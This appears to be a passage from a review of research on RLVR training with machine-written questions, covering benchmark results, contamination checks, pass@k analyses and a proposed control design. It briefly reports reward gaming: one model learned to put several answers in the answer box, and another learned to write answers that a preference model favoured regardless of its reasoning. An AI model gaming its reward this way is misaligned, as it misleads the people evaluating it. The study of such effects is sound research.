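As in the rest of *Golden Goose*, GPT-5 hid part of each text and wrote distractors. It used passages of 100 to 600 words and skipped pages without a suitable one. One passage describes an attempt to create 4,000 files whose names all had the same checksum, which failed after 61 files. The hidden text explains that an attacker could use this to stop another user from creating a file with a predictable name. One distractor claims that the attacker could block every file, even in private directories. A model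 has some basis for rejecting this, because the passage later describes shared directories as especially exposed.

The finished set had about 180,000 questions. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on it for 100 steps:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Best Primus model, built on Llama | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct after GooseReason-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-MCQ | 64.20 | 66.56 | 63.44 | 73.79 |
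| CyberMetric | 85.60 | 86.60 | 89.78 | 92.05 |
| SecEval | 49.66 | 50.62 | 70.44 | 71.14 |
| Average | 66.49 | 67.93 | 74.55 | 78.99 |

More than three quarters of the 4.44-point gain comes from CTI-MCQ, a test on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). Lu and colleagues emphasize that Primus gained only 1.44 points from much more extensive training on security text. But the two starting models were different, and Qwen was already 6.6 points ahead of Primus before its security training. Continuing to pretrain Qwen on the same pages would have been a better comparison. Training a copy of Qwen on the general GooseReason questions would have shown whether the security content mattered.

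#### Does multiple-choice training mainly help on multiple-choice tests?

All three security tests are multiple-choice, so some of the gain could come from practice at choosing among options. An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. They cut ten-option training questions to two options, then had a model write eight new distractors to bring them back to ten. On a ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.12% after training on the expanded questions and 52.44% after training on the two-option versions. Qwen2-7B scored 50.71% and 46.66%, respectively. Both training sets had the same questions and correct answers, so the expanded set gave the models no additional correct answers to learn.

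Guo and colleagues attribute these gains of about four points to the matching format, because distractors from much larger models worked no better than the model's own. Extra options also make lucky guesses rarer, which could explain some of the improvement. Their models were older and weaker than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so Qwen may have needed less training on the format.

Training on multiple choice can also improve answers to open questions. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a medical model trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions improved on both formats. A model trained on open questions improved less. It had learned to put several answers in the answer box, which raised its reward in training but lowered the judges' scores on the test.

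However, a model's measured ability can depend heavily on whether it sees answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models medical exam questions with and without the answer choices, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with them to 50.9% without. MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models in the study with specialist medical training, had the two largest drops. Some drop is unavoidable because a question may be ambiguous without its options, but this would affect all the models. A specialist model's lead on a multiple-choice test may therefore shrink when it has to produce the answer itself. Lu and colleagues tested their general GooseReason models mostly on problems without options, but they did not do this in the security field.

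### Fill-in-the-blank questions from a knowledge graph

In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in missing terms in agriculture, law and medicine. For each field they used 20 to 38 megabytes of text, including Chinese medical encyclopedias and material on rice biology. The legal text consisted of existing questions with open-ended answers that a program could not check.

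A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, turned the text into a knowledge graph, a network of entities, such as genes and diseases, and the stated relations between them. A program then picked a chain of three entities linked by two relations and hid one of the entities. The language model wrote a paragraph about the chain with a blank for the hidden entity, whose name became the reference answer. A rule can check such an answer, and the chain can combine facts from different documents.

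The paragraphs often give too much help. In one example, the missing term is the gene TRPV4, whose name abbreviates the question's description of what it encodes, the "transient receptor potential cation channel, subfamily V, member 4". In another, the answer is "post-transcriptional control" and the question describes regulation that occurs after RNA has been transcribed. Yuan and colleagues present both as questions that require deep understanding, but a model could answer either mainly from the wording.

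Errors in the graph can also produce wrong reference answers. Two doctoral students compared 200 entities and 200 relations with the original text and found that 97% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations agreed with it. If errors are independent, both relations in a chain are right about 91% of the time. An automated check rated only 81% of relations as accurate.

#### Scoring the reasoning as well

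Yuan and colleagues also reward the reasoning. For each question, a language model writes a checklist, starting from general criteria based on the marking schemes of Advanced Placement courses (college-level courses for American high-school pupils). A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each rollout and decides whether it meets each item. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + c\,(6 + p)$$

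where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *p* is the share of checklist items that the rollout meets, and the format reward is at most 0.75. A wrong answer earns nothing for its reasoning, however good it looks.

The checklist adds at most 1 to a reward of 6.75, but it has a large effect when all eight rollouts are correct. Suppose that four of them meet every item and four meet half. Their rewards are 7.75 and 7.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.00 and −1.00, the same as for four right and four wrong answers. Easy questions therefore continue to produce updates, but those updates reinforce whatever the smaller model scores highly.

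The checklists in the printed examples do not necessarily reward reasoning. The one for TRPV4 has seven items. One requires the correct gene, four require facts already in the question, such as the gene's position on chromosome 12 and its role in calcium signalling, and the last two require clear writing and no unfounded speculation. A rollout could meet all seven by copying out the question with the blank filled in.

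The checklist still improved the results. Without it, a model based on Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2 points lower on SeedBench, a test of seed science, 5.3 lower on LawBench and 2.6 lower on MedQA. The difference was largest in mathematics, which the training did not cover. The model scored 65.20% on MATH-500 with the checklist and 42.40% without it. The checklist may have helped mainly by getting the model to keep writing out its steps, since responses remained short without it.

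Giving the reasoning reward only for correct answers was also important. When Yuan and colleagues gave it regardless, the SeedBench score fell by 9.5 points. When they removed the answer reward entirely, the model wrote longer and longer responses until training ran out of memory.

#### What the fill-in-the-blank questions gained

The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the comparison model is the one from which training started. Each figure averages three tests, and the middle column gives the best of four other ways to generate questions:

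| Field | Untrained | Best other method | Knowledge-to-Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 63.07 | 66.01 | 69.16 |
| Law | 54.11 | 54.43 | 57.03 |
| Medicine | 67.19 | 67.02 | 69.12 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the reported gains are 9.0, 2.2 and 4.0 points, but they are measured against Alibaba's instruction-trained version, whereas the training started from the base model. Yuan and colleagues do not give the base model's scores, so the effect of their training is unknown. Their claim that training preserved or improved general reasoning has the same problem, because it rests on the Qwen models.

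In agriculture, the Llama model gained 12.8 points on SeedBench but less than 3 on each of the two broader tests. The training text was about rice, and several researchers had helped create both that text and SeedBench. The model may therefore have learned facts or terms that happen to be useful on SeedBench. Yuan and colleagues searched for long runs of tokens shared by the training questions and the tests, and found them in only 35 of 14,901 test questions even at the shortest length they tried. This makes copied questions unlikely, but a training question can contain the same fact as a test question in different words.

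They also compared weak and strong generators, a comparison that was missing for Webscale-RL. When a 7-billion-parameter model built the graph and wrote the questions and checklists instead of the 72-billion-parameter one, scores on the three main tests fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. A 14-billion-parameter generator did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. A large generator seems to offer only a small advantage, at least for fill-in-the-blank questions.

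### Financial questions with the document attached

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues started with 340 questions that experts had collected about 17 corporate credit agreements, the contracts under which companies borrow money. Their method breaks hard problems into easier ones and builds new problems from them, but it needed an extra step for documents. For each expert question, it searched for similar documents it had not yet used. A strong model copied a relevant passage from each document and identified a comparable company or contract term. The method then rebuilt the whole problem around the new passage.

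This produced about 25,000 candidates, of which 14,200, or about 42 for each expert question, were solved on some attempts but not all. Three strong models examined a sample of 50. At least two of them confirmed the reference answer for 80%, and all three never rejected the same answer. One of them, GPT-5.6, also scored 100 of the new finance problems and judged that 86% both preserved the original reasoning and differed substantially from the original problem. When a strong model simply wrote variations, only 17% met both criteria.

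Lu, Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the new problems, with a larger model comparing its final answers with the reference answers:

| Test | Before training | After training | Solved at least once in five attempts, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecQue | 32.4% | 39.3% | 43.1% | 52.5% |
| FinanceBench | 65.9% | 68.3% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose by 6.9 points on SecQue and 2.4 on FinanceBench, which both test analysis of companies' financial filings. Each training problem includes a passage containing the facts needed to answer it, so the model had to find the relevant terms and calculate with them. Memorizing a company's figures would not help much on a new document.

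The main weakness is that Lu, Kumar and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one. They did not repeat the comparisons with simple variations and existing problems that they had made in mathematics, so it is unknown how much the more elaborate method contributes. Unlike the other three projects' methods, theirs still depends on experts for its first questions.

### New facts or practice at the test?

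The four projects differ in how easily new facts or familiarity with the test could explain their gains:

| Question set | New facts | Practice at the test format | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioAlchemy | Possible on GPQA-Diamond | Likely, given the options and the response limit | None |
| GooseReason-Cyber | Possible, especially on CTI-MCQ | Likely, since training and tests are multiple-choice | Tests without options, but only for the general set |
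| Knowledge-to-Verification | Likely on SeedBench | Less likely, since training uses blanks and most tests use options | A check for copied questions, and mathematics tests |
| MagicBeanStalk, finance | Unlikely, since the passage is supplied | Possible, through practice at answering from a passage | The design of the questions, but no comparison |

Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing the explanations directly. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B by SFT on the same questions and short answers, which should teach the facts at least as directly as reinforcement learning does. The SFT model scored 54.12% on MedQA, compared with 78.45% for the full method. But it also fell to 14.80% on MATH-500, so it had probably learned to answer immediately, without reasoning. That habit, rather than a lack of facts, may explain its low MedQA score.

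Hsu and colleagues hoped that questions based on research papers would expand what a model knows, and did not try to separate facts from reasoning. This is a reasonable aim in a specialist field, since a hospital or a law firm may care more about correct answers than about how the model learned to give them. The relevant alternatives for this aim are continual pretraining on the same documents and letting the model look them up, but none of the four projects compared its questions with either method on the same starting model.

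## Testing whether the model learned to reason

At least six things can raise a model's score after training on machine-written questions, and an ordinary benchmark result does not tell them apart. A control, meaning an extra experiment that changes only one of them, can:

| Possible explanation | What the training did | Control |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Taught the model answers that also help on the test | Train on invented facts |
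| Better formatting | Taught the model to put its answer where the test software looks | Reward one copy for format alone |
| Practice at the test's format | Made the model better at, say, choosing among ten options | Ask the same test questions in another format |
| Contamination | Helped the model recall test questions it saw in pretraining | Test on problems newer than the model |
| More reliable use of existing ability | Made rare successes frequent | Give the untrained model many attempts |
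| A new general skill | Enabled the model to solve kinds of problem it could not solve before | Test with new facts, new formats and longer chains of reasoning |

Several of these can be true at once. A new general skill is the hardest to establish, because that requires ruling out the other five.

### Training on people who do not exist

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional worlds so that any gains could not come from learning new facts about the real world. Four scripts generated all the questions. PhantomWiki generates 25 fictional people, a short encyclopedia article about each, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend?" GSM-∞ generates arithmetic word problems, and the other two scripts produce puzzles about family trees and about who is lying. The researchers trained each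 model with GRPO on 10,000 questions from one script. The prompts contained all the evidence, which for PhantomWiki meant all 25 articles.

The tests were five sets of real multi-step questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The prompt again contained the evidence, mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how much they overlap with the reference answers. Qwen3-0.6B's F1 scores were 56% to 131% higher after training on PhantomWiki.

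Training on arithmetic problems also helped with questions about Wikipedia. Kabra and colleagues compared it with SFT on the worked solutions that the GSM-∞ script produces:

| Model | Training on GSM-∞ | GSM-∞ accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0.024 | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SFT | 0.774 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 0.645 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.135 | 0.594 |
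| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 0.774 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.853 | 0.666 |

The smaller model learned the arithmetic better from SFT but improved more on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning. Success on the training task is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. However, the SFT solutions were built from templates, and imitating more natural reasoning might have transferred better.

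To measure the effect of formatting, Kabra and colleagues trained each model for 3,000 steps, rewarding it only for marking its final answer in the required format. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43, so better formatting can produce a large gain. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose only from 0.36 to 0.38, and that of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Microsoft model, fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of the improvement in the Qwen3 and Phi models comes from learning to combine facts. This conclusion is too strong for Qwen3-1.7B, whose score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward. That increase is about two thirds of the model's gain from the arithmetic training, though standard errors of 0.02 make the share uncertain.

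Two further results support the view that the models learned a general skill. The training questions required at most nine linked articles or 20 arithmetic operations. On new fictional worlds and new arithmetic problems, some of which required longer chains of reasoning, accuracy improved at every length, including those not seen in training. Two of the real test sets also list the correct intermediate answers. As training went on, more of Qwen3-0.6B's responses contained these answers, although only the final answer earned a reward. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a response that mentions more names will contain more of the intermediate answers by chance. The questions in one of the two sets, CofCA, were rewritten so that remembered facts do not help, so better recall is unlikely to explain the gains on it.

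The experiment is encouraging but indirect evidence for training on questions that a language model writes from documents. Scripts wrote the experiment's questions, so the reference answers were correct and the facts were certainly new. The prompt always contained the information needed to answer, whereas Webscale-RL trains a model without the document. The main experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test worked better than training on fictional ones, perhaps because it also taught the style of the questions.

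### Handing one model's reasoning to another

Those tests used questions with short answers. In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) studied open-ended questions, where another model judges the response. They separated the reasoning from the answer by having one model write the reasoning and a second model continue from it as if it had written that reasoning itself. Better reasoning should lead the second model to a better answer.

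They tried this with Qwen3 models of different sizes on competition mathematics and on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent was GPT-4:

| Reasoning written by | Answer written by | MATH accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model | 1.7B model | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B model | 1.7B model | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| 1.7B model | 8B model | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| 8B model | 8B model | 83.5% | 67.7% |

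In mathematics, the result depended almost entirely on which model wrote the reasoning, partly because mathematical reasoning usually ends with the answer, which the model writing the answer only has to copy. On AlpacaEval 2, better reasoning raised the small model's score by 11 points, but replacing the model that wrote the answer added 15.

These figures compare large and small models, not the same model before and after RLVR, so they don't directly test the claim in the paper's title. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that open models trained by RLVR on mathematics do worse in chat than ordinary instruction-trained models.

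Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B directly on open-ended questions from ExpertQA, with a preference model supplying the reward. They then exchanged reasoning and answers between the old and new versions, and did the same for a copy trained on mathematics:

| Reasoning | Answer | ExpertQA reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 0.1842 | 55.00% |
| After training | Before training | 0.1849 | 62.60% |
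| Before training | After training | 0.2148 | 62.45% |
| After training | After training | 0.2182 | 64.20% |

On ExpertQA, the new reasoning by itself barely raised the reward. The model had learned to write answers that the preference model scored highly, regardless of the reasoning before them. The pattern was less extreme in two models from other families, where the new reasoning raised the reward by 7% and 11% and the new answers raised it by 19% and 16%. In mathematics, the trained model did nearly as well with the old reasoning as the old model did with the new, so swapping the reasoning does not show whether the reasoning or the answers mattered more. Li and colleagues nevertheless consider reasoning decisive in mathematics, in contrast to ExpertQA.

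Their remedy, START, has two stages. In the first, the reward is based on the whole response but updates only the reasoning tokens, so the model cannot raise its reward by polishing its answers. The second stage trains both the reasoning and the answer as usual. The final model won 59% of direct comparisons with one trained by ordinary GRPO. When the untrained model wrote the answers, START's reasoning scored 0.1876 and GRPO's scored 0.1849, but that is only about a tenth of START's total gain over the untrained model.

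The same exchange would be useful for short-answer questions if the experimenter cuts off the reasoning before the answer appears. If the trained model's reasoning does not help the untrained model, the training has probably improved only the final answer. If it does help, the reasoning may contain either a better argument or a newly learned fact, and the experimenter would need a test with fictional facts to tell which.

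### When a learned strategy does not carry over

Kabra and colleagues' models learned to combine facts, but other studies disagree about how well reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills, often scoring above 69%, but usually failed problems that required two of them together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models did learn to combine programming skills. They also improved on harder versions of the training tasks, though less as the difficulty rose, and solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution. The paper suggests that its programming tasks only required joining known pieces, whereas the mathematics problems required new steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found that models combined skills better after reinforcement learning, on puzzles that apply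 several text operations in turn. HotpotQA's questions similarly require joining known pieces, so success on them does not imply that a model can invent a new method.

Model size may also matter. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compared RLVR with SFT on questions about cause and effect. RLVR transferred better to other types of question in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but models with 3 billion failed to reason both before and after training. In mathematics, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning transferred better to other tasks than SFT did at every model size it examined.

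A model can also learn a good method and then drop it when the problems get harder. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and an output, and asked for two inputs that produce that output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5 and the output is 24, a model can work backwards one digit at a time. The first digit must be 2 or 7 and the second 4 or 9, so 24, 29, 74 and 79 are all correct. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. They call it enumeration when the model guesses whole inputs and tests each one.

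After training on 18 functions, the model solved about 90% of similar problems with functions it had not seen, and used derivation in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets of problems, with longer outputs or functions that changed the length of the input, it used derivation less than half the time. In most of its failures, it listed guesses until it reached the token limit. Accuracy fell to 6% on the set with functions that changed the input's length.

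Pang and Wang then replaced half the training problems with ones that had a single correct input. The new problems were no harder, and they resembled the test less, since the test asked for several inputs. Yet the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder problems and solved many more of them. A single answer makes each backward step certain, which probably reinforced working backward. This result favours questions with one answer, though it comes from puzzles. It also shows that a test set drawn from the same source as the training questions can miss a serious weakness.

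Training curves may give an early warning of memorization. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* recorded when the average training reward first reached 99% of its maximum. Trained on only eight mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach that point and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8. According to the paper, a model whose reward rises slowly is learning methods that transfer, whereas one whose reward rises quickly is memorizing the answers. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but the reasoning in them less often supported the final answer. SFT on worked reasoning before RLVR corrected this, but SFT on final solutions alone did not.

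Some of this transfer required suspiciously few questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 from eight mathematics questions and 32.3 points from eight science questions. Eight science questions can hardly teach that much mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had, such as the ability to solve the problems in an acceptable format or a memory of the test. How quickly the reward rises may predict improvement on benchmarks without showing what kind of improvement it is.

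### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will probably fail on a single try but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, to look for abilities that a single attempt would miss. If RLVR only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays the same or falls.

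In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

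A model given many attempts can also reach the correct answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to school arithmetic problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning at least once. This check is necessary for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

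The developers of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning for unusually long, replied that earlier models had not trained for long enough. Yang (2026) tested that model and eight other public ones, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. In most cases where the untrained model seemed to overtake the trained one, the difference could have been chance. Under the usual token limits, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the nine models, and only narrowly. It was not significant for any of them after a correction for the number of tests.

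The token limits themselves distorted the comparison. Untrained models write longer responses, and a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, this cut off 30.6% of one untrained model's responses but only 12.2% of its trained version's. Yang therefore raised the limit to 32,000 and collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one of the main training sets:

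| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Reliable evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Long training did not prevent the loss in ProRL, but neither of the larger models showed a reliable loss. The losses in the small models came from a few problems. On two problems from the 2024 AIME, the untrained model had succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. RLVR improved average performance on hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the untrained model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Showing it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually didn't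 help.

Yang also trained four versions of one model with GRPO and one with SFT, and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. The GRPO versions all fell behind the untrained model after about 200 attempts, but the SFT version stayed ahead of it throughout.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 can hide some gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. That training can still make the model's solutions less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Meanwhile, the model began to solve some problems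 it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests.

The model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems before training, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The rise from training on unsolved problems is better evidence of new abilities, because chance should affect both models equally.

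Help from a teacher model has produced larger gains. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of them, and the model imitated these before its reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that new methods come from a teacher, though here very few examples were enough.

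The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it improved pass@1 and pass@32 when it began from a pretrained model, though thirty-two attempts are too few to rule out that the pretrained model could already solve the same questions very rarely. When the model had already imitated solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k at larger *k*. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal states and found that RLVR changed their outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors.

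Most of this evidence suggests that RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, with small gains and losses at the edge of what a model can solve. That is still an improvement for someone who needs a correct answer on the first try. None of these experiments used questions written from ordinary documents.

### Tests the model has already seen

Many of the scores in this research come from Qwen2.5 models on public mathematics tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether these models had seen the problems before by showing them only the first 60% of each problem. The table shows how often a model completed the rest word for word:

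| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it did so for 2%. The Qwen models' pretraining data almost certainly included many of the older problems.

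Contamination matters for the results of training on machine-written questions because much of Webscale-RL's lead came from MATH-500, and much of the gain from open questions in *Nemotron-CrossThink* came from AMC problems. Contamination also affects the model before reinforcement learning, so it does not necessarily explain a difference in scores before and after. But a model may recall a problem only some of the time, and training can make it do so more often, which would look just like better reasoning.

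To test training without this problem, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Rewards based on the correct answer steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random and wrong rewards did not. After training with correct rewards, the model did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. Llama did not, so the result may depend on what a model has already learned.

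They also found that the official chat format made the untrained Qwen models score much lower on MATH-500. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach with a plain prompt. Researchers therefore need to test an untrained model with several prompts before measuring improvement over it.

### A test for machine-written questions

No published experiment has applied all these controls to questions written from documents. A suitable design would train several copies of one model, with the same number of questions, rollouts and tokens per response wherever the method allows:

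| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Main | RLVR on questions from real documents, without the documents |
| SFT | Imitation on the same question-answer pairs |
| Format only | The same questions, with a reward for any answer in the right format |
| Real passages | RLVR on the same questions, with the source passage in the prompt |
| Fictional passages | The same as real passages, but with names, dates and numbers changed throughout |
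| Mathematics only | RLVR on mathematics questions of similar difficulty |

The fictional copy needs the passage because nobody can answer a question about an invented fact without it. It therefore differs from the main copy in both the facts and the presence of a passage, so a copy with real passages is needed to separate their effects. For SFT, training only on short reference answers could teach the model to answer without reasoning, as probably happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. A second SFT copy should therefore be trained on full responses that reached the reference answer.

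The developer would set some documents aside before training and write test questions from both groups. In a closed-book test, the model sees only the question. In an open-book test, it also sees the passage, with new fictional names and figures so that recall cannot help. Some open-book questions should need more steps than any in training. Every question should come in a short-answer and a multiple-choice version, and a public benchmark should accompany a newer test of the same subject. The explanations then predict different results:

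| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| New facts | Closed-book scores rise for the training documents but not for the others. SFT does about as well as RLVR. |
| Better formatting | The format-only copy gains as much as the main copy. |
| Practice at the test's format | The gain shrinks when the same questions appear in the other format. |
| Contamination | Scores rise on the older public benchmark but not on the newer test. |
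| More reliable use of existing ability | Open-book scores rise at one attempt, but the untrained model catches up with many attempts. |
| A new general skill | Open-book scores rise even for longer chains and many attempts, and fictional passages work about as well as real ones. |

If the mathematics copy gains as much as the main copy on open-book tests, the model may have learned a general skill, but the machine-written questions were not needed to teach it.

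The test has to be large. With 500 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than many of the gains in this field. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Yang's analysis also supports using more questions rather than more attempts at each one. Repeated training runs are also necessary, because the scores of two almost identical mixtures in *Nemotron-CrossThink* differed so much.

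The results will probably support more than one explanation. Suppose that on open-book questions the untrained model scores 50%, the format-only copy 54%, the copy trained on fictional passages 59% and the copy trained on real passages 60%. Formatting would account for about 4 points of the 10-point gain, and real facts for at most about 1. The other 5 would come from better reasoning over a passage, and giving the untrained model repeated attempts would show how much of that reasoning it could already do.
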